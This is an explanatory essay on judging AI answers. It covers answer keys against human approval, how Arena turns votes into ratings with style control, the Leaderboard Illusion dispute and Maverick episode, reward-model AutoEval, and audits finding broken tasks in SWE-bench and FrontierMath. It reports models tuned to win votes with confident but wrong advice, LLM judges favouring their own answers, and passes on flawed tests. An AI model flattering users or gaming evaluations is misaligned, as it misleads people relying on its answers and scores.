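# Human approval and benchmark scores as standards of correctness for AI answers

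## What can it mean to call an AI answer correct?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text. Developers, researchers and customers mostly judge a model's answers in one of two ways. They can give the model a test and compare its responses with an answer key, meaning the reference answers or automatic checks that decide whether a response counts as right. Or they can show its answers to people and ask which ones they like. The two methods often rank the same models differently. Some of that disagreement comes from poor measurement, but a good part of it arises because people use the word "correct" to mean several different things.

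Calling an AI answer correct can mean that it is true, that it matches an answer key, that someone who reads it approves of it, or that it serves the person who acts on it. An answer that meets one of these standards often meets the others, so it rarely matters which one a speaker has in mind, but it matters a great deal when an answer meets some standards and fails others.

### One headache, two answers

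Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the worst headache of her life came on within seconds, that her neck feels stiff and that light hurts her eyes, and asks what to do. The chatbot could reply in one line that this could be bleeding around the brain and she should call an ambulance now. Or it could fill the screen with a friendly opening, headings, an explanation of how migraines work, and advice to drink water, take a painkiller and rest in a dark room. Near the end, it mentions bleeding in a list of rare causes, then confidently tells her that her symptoms fit a migraine and can wait until morning.

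The wording is imaginary, but the transcripts of a British trial contain a very similar case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe two people who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

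The short answer is true, because such symptoms can mean a bleed, and a bleed is an emergency. Calling the ambulance remains good advice even if a scan later shows a migraine, since nobody could have known that from her message. The long answer is harder to judge. It may contain thirty separate claims, of which a neurologist would accept twenty-nine, and believing the other one could kill her. Anyone who only counted true claims would still rate the answer as excellent.

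An answer key replaces this open-ended inquiry with a comparison to what experts wrote down beforehand. For the trial, three doctors drafted ten medical scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. If the key is the course of action, only the short answer to the headache question would be marked correct. Both answers would be marked correct for naming a relevant condition, because the long one mentions bleeding, though far down its list. The choice of key also made a large difference in the trial. When Bean and colleagues gave three models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%.

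Answer keys also have faults. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) estimates that the highest attainable score on its multiple-choice test of the UK government's public health guidance is 97%. Members of the public with a search engine and about two minutes per question scored 88%.

A reader with no medical training may well prefer the longer of the two answers because it looks as if someone took more care over it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested something close to this with 300 lay participants. They took real patients' questions from an online health forum, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to judge whether each answer was accurate. Participants then rated some of these answers alongside answers written by doctors. The participants found the AI answers with low accuracy scores about as valid and trustworthy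 as the doctors' answers, and said they were strongly inclined to follow these AI answers.

Length cannot explain that result, since every type of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. But the "low accuracy" category could include an answer that received one "yes" and three "maybes" from physicians, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The model is also old by now. Still, ordinary readers in the experiment gave little sign of noticing a difference that physicians had noticed.

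Whether an answer helps the person who acts on it is a separate question, and even the short answer may fail to do so. If told only to call an ambulance, the woman with the headache might think the advice alarmist and go to bed anyway. A sentence on why a sudden onset matters might persuade her to call, so some of the length that wins approval may be useful.

Bean and colleagues designed their trial to measure this last standard. They asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in a scenario and what to do about it, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better at naming relevant conditions and about equally well at choosing a course of action. Part of the gap between the models and their users arose because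 users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users also left relevant conditions out of their final answers after those conditions had come up in the conversation. One participant gave "the AI seemed pretty confident" as the reason for a choice.

Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were no longer new when the results came out, and newer ones may ask better questions. But there is still a gap between what a model can answer and what a person gets out of it, and neither an answer key nor a reader's first impression measures that gap.

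### Benchmarks, votes and reward models

Most published claims about which model is best are based on whether the models' answers match an answer key or whether people approve of them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions that a program can mark without human help. For tasks without a single right response, researchers often have a second language model, called an LLM judge, mark the answers.

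A preference vote is one person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt (the text the user typed). The best-known public source of such votes is Arena, a website that launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor chooses one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model.

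Developers train a reward model on people's choices until it can predict which answers people will approve of. It gives each answer a numerical score, which can stand in for a human verdict millions of times over. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores as a training signal to adjust the assistant towards high-scoring answers.

Human approval therefore shapes models as well as grading them, and it matters whose approval it is. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way with a team of 40 contractors. They noted that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to "human values" in general. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model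 to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

### Why the key and the vote took over

Truth and usefulness are used less often as standards because they take more work to establish, not because anyone decided they matter less. Checking thirty claims about headaches takes a specialist an afternoon. Finding out whether advice helps takes something like the British trial, which needed hundreds of recruits to test three models on ten scenarios. A developer who wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's cannot wait for either.

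An answer key costs money to write, but anyone can then use it to mark any number of models and get the same results. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper on the voting site's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote that tests with fixed questions and known answers prevailed partly because they are "inexpensive and reproducible". But such tests suit only some of what people want from a chatbot. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent in, 45.6% were requests to generate text. Classification and question-answering from a supplied text, the tasks easiest to write a key for, together made up about 6%.

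Human approval can be used to judge the remaining answers, but it used to be expensive too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Experts were the hardest evaluators to get. Ion Stoica, one of Arena's founders, recalled that nearly all the experts he asked to evaluate models declined for lack of time, according to ZDNet Korea's summary of Hind's *Gaming the Arena* (2025), a study of how public voting came to dominate AI evaluation.

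Arena offered visitors free use of models, including ones that normally cost money, instead of paying them for judgments. Visitors brought their own questions. Chiang and colleagues asked them only to compare two answers, because strangers will never mark single answers by a common standard but can usually say which of two they prefer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, put the total at more than three million. That spring, Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were now evaluating billions of dollars of investment on the basis of the site's scores.

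Scoring by votes is less strictly repeatable than scoring by answer key, though. Anyone can run the same comparison again next month, but with different voters, who bring different questions and perhaps different expectations. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) is about this problem. Many models on Arena are fixed versions, but the public that judges them changes and, as the title suggests, has become harder to please.

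### The case for votes in 2023

Human approval and benchmark scores conflicted in the InstructGPT work. Ouyang and colleagues found that the models their contractors preferred scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. They also found that public datasets did not reflect well how customers used the models. They could recover much of the loss in scores by changing the training, and they treated it largely as a side effect to minimise.

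A year later Zheng and colleagues made it into an argument about measurement. They wrote of a "fundamental discrepancy" between what users found useful in chatbots and what conventional benchmarks rewarded. Their evidence came from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta that had learned from raw text and had no training as assistants, and from Vicuna, a family of chatbots that the group made by training LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared. To compare them they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. (GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time.)

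| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on about 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |

The larger LLaMA scored higher than the small Vicuna on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but less than half as high in conversation. A raw language model tends to ramble and repeat itself when a person wants a reply, so a benchmark that ranks it above a working assistant misses something important.

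But the same figures can also be read as showing that a model's conversational score can rise sharply with little gain in knowledge. A few thousand conversations can teach a model very little about the world, and the small Vicuna's MMLU score was almost the same as the small LLaMA's, while its conversational score was more than twice as high. Zheng and colleagues also said that the selected conversations had quickly taught the model "a style preferred by GPT-4", and approximately by people, without much improving its knowledge.

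The paper's opening example shows the same difficulty. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life. LLaMA's reply to the second question is repetitive and nearly useless. Vicuna's gives three tidy examples, and GPT-4 judged it relevant and accurate. But according to the first example, the purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans, whereas the textbook effect of buying bonds is to raise their price and lower interest rates. Vicuna's answer was still the better of the two, so GPT-4's verdict was defensible as a comparison, but GPT-4 was wrong to call the answer accurate.

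Zheng and colleagues still recommended using both answer keys and votes, and acknowledged that their score combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in one number. That June, their organisation, LMSYS, accordingly published a leaderboard with three columns in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023): a rating from 42,000 votes, the MT-Bench score and MMLU.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *RSI Arena*, a study in which AI agents trained other models. They ran 20 benchmarks but wrote that, because such models exist to serve people, "the ultimate test is whether users prefer them". This assumes that an answer serves people if they like it when they read it, which the headache example puts in doubt.

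### Questions a vote can settle

For some questions, treating human approval as the standard of correctness is harmless. One MT-Bench task is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. If readers find one post more engaging than another, then it is more engaging to them, and no expert has an answer key that could overrule them. The same is mostly true of tone, taste, and how much explanation someone wants.

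Another task in the same set gives the function *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 and asks for *f*(2). The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, and it would still be 0 if every voter on Arena preferred 4. The same is true of questions about the safe dose of a drug, the date of a treaty or the validity of a proof. People's approval may be evidence that an answer to such a question is right, but it cannot make the answer right.

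Many real requests contain both kinds of question. The woman with the headache is the best judge of whether she wants a gentle answer or a blunt one, but she isn't qualified to judge whether she can wait until morning. A single vote on the whole answer combines her verdicts on both. People also vote on answers to requests where the facts matter but no answer key is available. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes impossible.

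## How do public votes become a leaderboard score, and can it be gamed?

Suppose the woman with the headache had typed her question into Arena, seen the short answer about the ambulance beside the long one about migraines, and voted for the long one. Her vote would count toward the leaderboard scores that AI companies and their investors follow closely.

### From one vote to a rating

Arena first decides whether to count the vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a dated list of changes to the method, the site throws out conversations in which the user tried to identify the model, for instance by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. It also thins out the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. A worried woman asking her own question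 would pass all of these checks.

The calculation itself needs to know only which two models met and which one won. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and video-game players. Each competitor gets one number, and the gap between two competitors' numbers determines how often one should beat the other. If *D* is model A's rating minus model B's, then on the usual scale

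P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. With equal ratings, *D* is 0 and the probability is one half. With a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes.

| Rating lead | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
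| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A 100-point lead is large on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often a few points apart, but the weaker model still wins more than a third of the time. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change them, and a rating of 1,400 is not a count of correct answers.

To find the ratings, a computer searches for the set of numbers that makes the whole record of votes most probable. This lets it compare models that have never met. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the calculation puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes between them. That is reasonable only if strength carries over from one opponent, and from one kind of question, to another. (The site's first version used Elo, the chess system, which adjusts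 players' ratings after each game.)

For a model that already has 3,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength, one more win adds roughly a tenth of a point to its rating. Chance still affects the rating considerably after a few thousand votes. If the opponents' ratings are known exactly, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 12 points after 3,000. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and usually waits for more. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the public release of the rating software, includes an example that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131.

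Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to votes on less common pairings, because new models have fewer votes than old ones. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the ranking.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

The woman chose the longer answer, and Arena's voters in general lean the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for this called style control. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model but adds a term for how the two answers look:

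ln(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × *z*

Here *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ (gamma) is the advantage a longer answer gets regardless of which model wrote it. The computer estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. Multiplying a strength by about 174 converts it to rating points.

LMSYS first divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the gap hardly matters, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it matters a lot. LMSYS then rescaled the ratios so that one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, a typical amount by which the ratios vary from vote to vote.

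The estimate for γ was 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer has odds of winning of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which means it wins about 56% of the time. This advantage equals 0.249 × 174, or about 43 rating points. A developer who made a model's answers that much longer than its rivals', and changed nothing else, would gain about as much as from substantially improving the model.

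Formatting mattered much less than length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, each worth about five points or fewer. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient included some of the effect of length.

Adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranks of several well-known models in 2024:

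| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Many people had wondered how GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small, cheap models, could rank as high as much larger ones. The style of their answers was a good part of the reason.

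But the correction can remove too much or too little. LMSYS acknowledged that because it only observed votes and did not run an experiment, it could not rule out that something else, such as working through the reasoning, made answers both longer and better. The calculation doesn't separate useful length, such as a sentence that persuades the woman to call the ambulance, from padding. It also adjusts only for its four measures, so a warm tone, an air of confidence and a false reassurance that the headache can wait until morning still count in full towards the rating.

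Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival voting site. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also uses the Bradley–Terry model, and adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into a comparison partway through. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. It now estimates and removes both effects.

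### What the rating leaves out

On a conference slide in 2024, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Arena measures the satisfaction of people who choose to compare chatbots on its website. They aren't sampled from the population, and they aren't typical of chatbot users. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they lean towards software developers, which affects what they ask. In one published set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The study also noted that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded the long contracts and reports that many office workers would want help with.

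The mix of questions also changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is good at Russian could gain rating points over such a period without changing.

When Arena set up a separate ranking for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. A hospital or law firm choosing a model could reasonably care more about those prompts than about the rest. Arena also publishes rankings for medicine, law and other fields, but most people quote the overall rating.

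Nobody checks the facts before a vote counts, and the vote of the woman with the headache counts as much as a neurologist's. In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that people find some aspects of an answer hard to judge and added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. It picks a random sample of votes, splits both answers into individual claims, and keeps the claims that a web search could settle. Search agents, AI systems that look things up online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a separate "factuality" contest, and the combined ranking gives these contests a weight of 25% and human votes 75%. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it loses if they are false on the whole and ties if they are true.

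Arena had processed more than two million claims this way by the time it launched the ranking. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were judged true. Answers averaged five claims each, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Models' approval correlated positively but weakly with their factual accuracy, and most of the models voters liked best lost points as the ranking gave more weight to facts.

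An average also treats all claims alike, so the long headache answer could score almost 97% despite its one dangerous claim. It might beat the one-line answer if the search agents didn't fully confirm that one line. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defends the low weight by pointing out that a model can avoid all errors by claiming nothing. It adds that people would prefer a short, fully true answer to a long, mostly true one only when the stakes are extremely high. The stakes are that high in the headache question, and a ranking averaged over everybody's questions isn't designed for such cases.

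### Why the best of many scores is too high

All of this applies even if everyone behaves well. In spring 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Arena's rules also gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. The paper disclosed that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. The researchers combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons directly from the site between January and March 2025, which let them count unreleased models that companies were testing under made-up names.

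They found 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. The companies could see how each version scored and then release whichever one they liked.

Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. If a company submits the same model 27 times under different names and each copy collects 1,000 votes, chance alone will spread the ratings around the true value with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 22 points too high on average. The expected gain is about 6 points with two copies and 1,000 votes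 each, and about 13 points with 27 copies and 3,000 votes each.

Cohere tried this on a small scale on the live site. It entered one of its models twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. It then entered two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The second pair shows why the size of the effect is hard to estimate. If two versions differ, part of the gap between their scores is luck and part reflects a real difference in how well voters like them, so a company that picks the higher-scoring version gains from both. The paper also simulated the practice, but the researchers chose how much the versions differed in true strength. Its text also describes the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and a gain of about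 50 from testing 20.

### Learning from the voters

A company that tests many models also sees many prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% between them. Part of the difference came from how often the site chose each model. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt sent to that model, but a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving it.

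Past prompts are useful because people repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January.

To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of a similar-sized Llama model. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. The paper's much-quoted "112%" is the relative increase from the first figure to the last. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

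The training more than doubled the models' success with an Arena-style judge, while their knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Vicuna had shown a similar pattern two years earlier. The gain may still have value, since a model can become more useful by learning what people ask and how they like their answers.

The paper's last criticism was about models withdrawn from voting. Arena had officially retired 47, but the researchers counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing to voters. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on the questions people were asking at the time, and the calculation compares it with newer models through opponents they have in common. The paper likens this to inferring a tennis ranking from chess results. In a simulation with four models where the kind of question gradually changed, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

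### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's testing had already caused a public row a few weeks before the study came out. In early April 2025, its new model Maverick, from the Llama 4 family, entered Arena in second place. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, people who tried it were confused because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. They were probably using a different model, since Meta had given Arena a version "optimized for conversationality" and released another to the public.

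In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena, as the site was then called, wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the high-scoring entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests so that people could read the answers, promised to test the public version, and said it would tighten its rules.

This could happen without anyone faking a vote. Voters preferred the experimental Maverick, and its rating may have recorded that preference accurately. But a developer who looked at the leaderboard and then downloaded Llama 4 would have been relying on a different model's score. The episode also suggests that Meta thought a model tuned to win votes was different enough from one fit for release to be worth building separately.

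### Arena's reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the paper's claims, but some of the disagreements look smaller on inspection. LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and its figures for the two add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

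LMArena said that the simulated score gains had nothing to do with real conditions on the site. It calculated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. The 11-point figure is plausible, since the simple calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical copies. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the count. A model that starts 22 points too high after 1,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more.

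The response also correctly pointed out that the scores of Cohere's two identical models had overlapping margins of error. The 17-point gap was unremarkable, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random variation.

LMArena's objection to the 112% figure was stronger. The experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so no humans voted. The paper had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do well on one will do equally well on the other.

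LMArena responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It acknowledged that larger labs submit more models because they build more. Even if every developer has the same right to test many versions, a company with dozens of them benefits more than a university group with one.

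Some of the rules have changed since then. In September 2025, Arena began labeling a score "preliminary" if most of its votes might date from before the model's release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Under Arena's policy that month (LMArena, 2025), voters still saw higher-rated models more often. By April 2026, under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), most public models had a roughly equal chance of being shown. That policy also addressed the Maverick affair directly by requiring any company that wanted a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model. Arena removes the score if it finds otherwise.

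The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meets some of the paper's demands and leaves others alone:

| What *The Leaderboard Illusion* asked for | Arena's policy in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers receive private results and may withdraw a model |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three | No fixed cap; as many as the system can handle |
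| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | Arena retires models at its own discretion |
| Choose models for comparison fairly | Roughly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

A company can therefore still test many versions and release the one that voters like best, but the part of the score that came from luck won't last long.

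### Rigged votes

Researchers have also studied vote rigging, in which someone works out which model wrote an answer and votes for it regardless of quality. The site relies on hiding the models' names, but models have recognisable habits, and some answers reveal who made the model. Many models near the top are only a few points apart, so a small share of false votes can change their order. Arena's main published defences are filters for revealed identities and abnormal voting. These will probably catch careless attempts more easily than attempts by someone patient who votes like an ordinary user most of the time.

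The companies with the most to gain have less risky ways to raise a score, though, such as testing more versions of a model or training on what voters have liked before.

### A business with the labs as customers

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. In September 2025 it started selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI labs and other firms detailed reports on how Arena's users judge their models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million within eight months, more than three times the rate of the previous December. Arena (2026) reports an audience of more than 10 million people a month and more than 82 million votes. Constantin counts just over 10 million side-by-side evaluations, so Arena's figure may include other kinds of vote.

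The labs that Arena ranks are now also its customers. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reported that they are among its funders and that Arena was valued at $1.7 billion. None of this shows that Arena has favoured anyone, and it has published its rating software and a record of every change, which makes its method easier to check. But it releases only some of its votes, so outsiders can confirm the arithmetic for those and have to trust Arena about the rest.

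### Ratings without voters

Collecting enough votes on a new model takes days. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which produces a provisional rating in under an hour by replacing human voters with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. To rate a new model, the system takes real prompts and answers from the site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference in scores into each answer's probability of winning. These artificial votes go into the usual calculation together with real votes on other models, and Arena keeps a label on the resulting rating until real votes on the new model replace it.

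Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. Its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better-liked one over 90% of the time. It also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 acting as judges. In another study, summarised in September 2026, Arena found that such judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do.

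These results are impressive for predicting votes, but they provide no new evidence about whether the answers are correct, because the reward model learned from people who mostly couldn't check. If voters prefer a confident, well-organised answer that tells a woman with a brain bleed to go to bed, a reward model that predicts votes accurately will score that answer higher too. The test also used models whose makers had no chance to train against this reward model, so the agreement might be lower for a model trained to score well on it.

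Arena has since shown that a developer with enough of its votes can climb its leaderboard. In October 2026 it reported training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million votes from the site and a written list of criteria. The model rose to second place in Arena's live image ranking. This experiment used real voters, unlike the ArenaHard experiment that LMArena had criticised the year before. But it involved images, for which people's taste is a much better standard than it is for medical advice, and the written criteria may have contributed some of the gain.

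### Judging agents by what users do

Since June 2026, visitors have also been able to give a model a whole task, such as building a small program, and let it work through many steps. Arena's *Product Changelog* calls this Agent Mode. It is hard to tell from a single vote at the end which step went wrong, so the ranking for these sessions relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file, objecting or asking the model to try again. Arena presented this as a way for evaluation to keep up with users' increasingly varied and difficult requests.

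Traces of behaviour like these need as much interpretation as votes do. One of Arena's measures, "steerability", originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to do well, and one that got the task right the first time earned nothing. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the formula to count every step it can judge. Two weeks later, it also changed a measure of how models use the command line, because the old version had covered only sessions in which something had already gone wrong.

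## How far can a benchmark score be trusted?

Arena keeps revising its formulas because votes and clicks need so much interpretation. Benchmarks also depend on human judgment. A program can count the responses that match an answer key, but somebody had to write the key, decide how much to penalize a wrong answer, and choose tasks that resemble the work people want done. In 2026, auditors found hundreds of faulty questions in three of the best-known benchmarks.

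### Tests that fail correct code

Until early 2026, AI companies usually showed how well a new model could program by reporting its score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark consists of real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the problem was fixed, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that the rest of the code still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

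These tests determine whether the benchmark counts an answer as correct. The projects' programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works just as well. OpenAI tried to remove such cases when it created the Verified version in 2024. Three software developers screened each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, later estimated in its *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the remaining problems had errors.

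By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

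In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so they would crash on a working solution that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task hadn't asked for. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

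### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited that one too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

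The other 445 tasks went through only the automated filter, so the true share could be higher. But *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, cites an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Part of the difference is that OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers most often chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

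The 80.3% pass rate suggests that faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. The best model passed about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to satisfy a bad test, and others may be incomplete or memorised fixes.

Mathematics benchmarks might have fewer such problems, because experts can usually agree on whether an answer is right. FrontierMath is a set of original math problems with answers that a program can check. Most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but cautiously allows for errors in 10%. It estimates that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach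 for the models of the time.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version the following month. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. That is about four times the error rate Epoch AI had allowed for when it estimated how many problems were out of reach.

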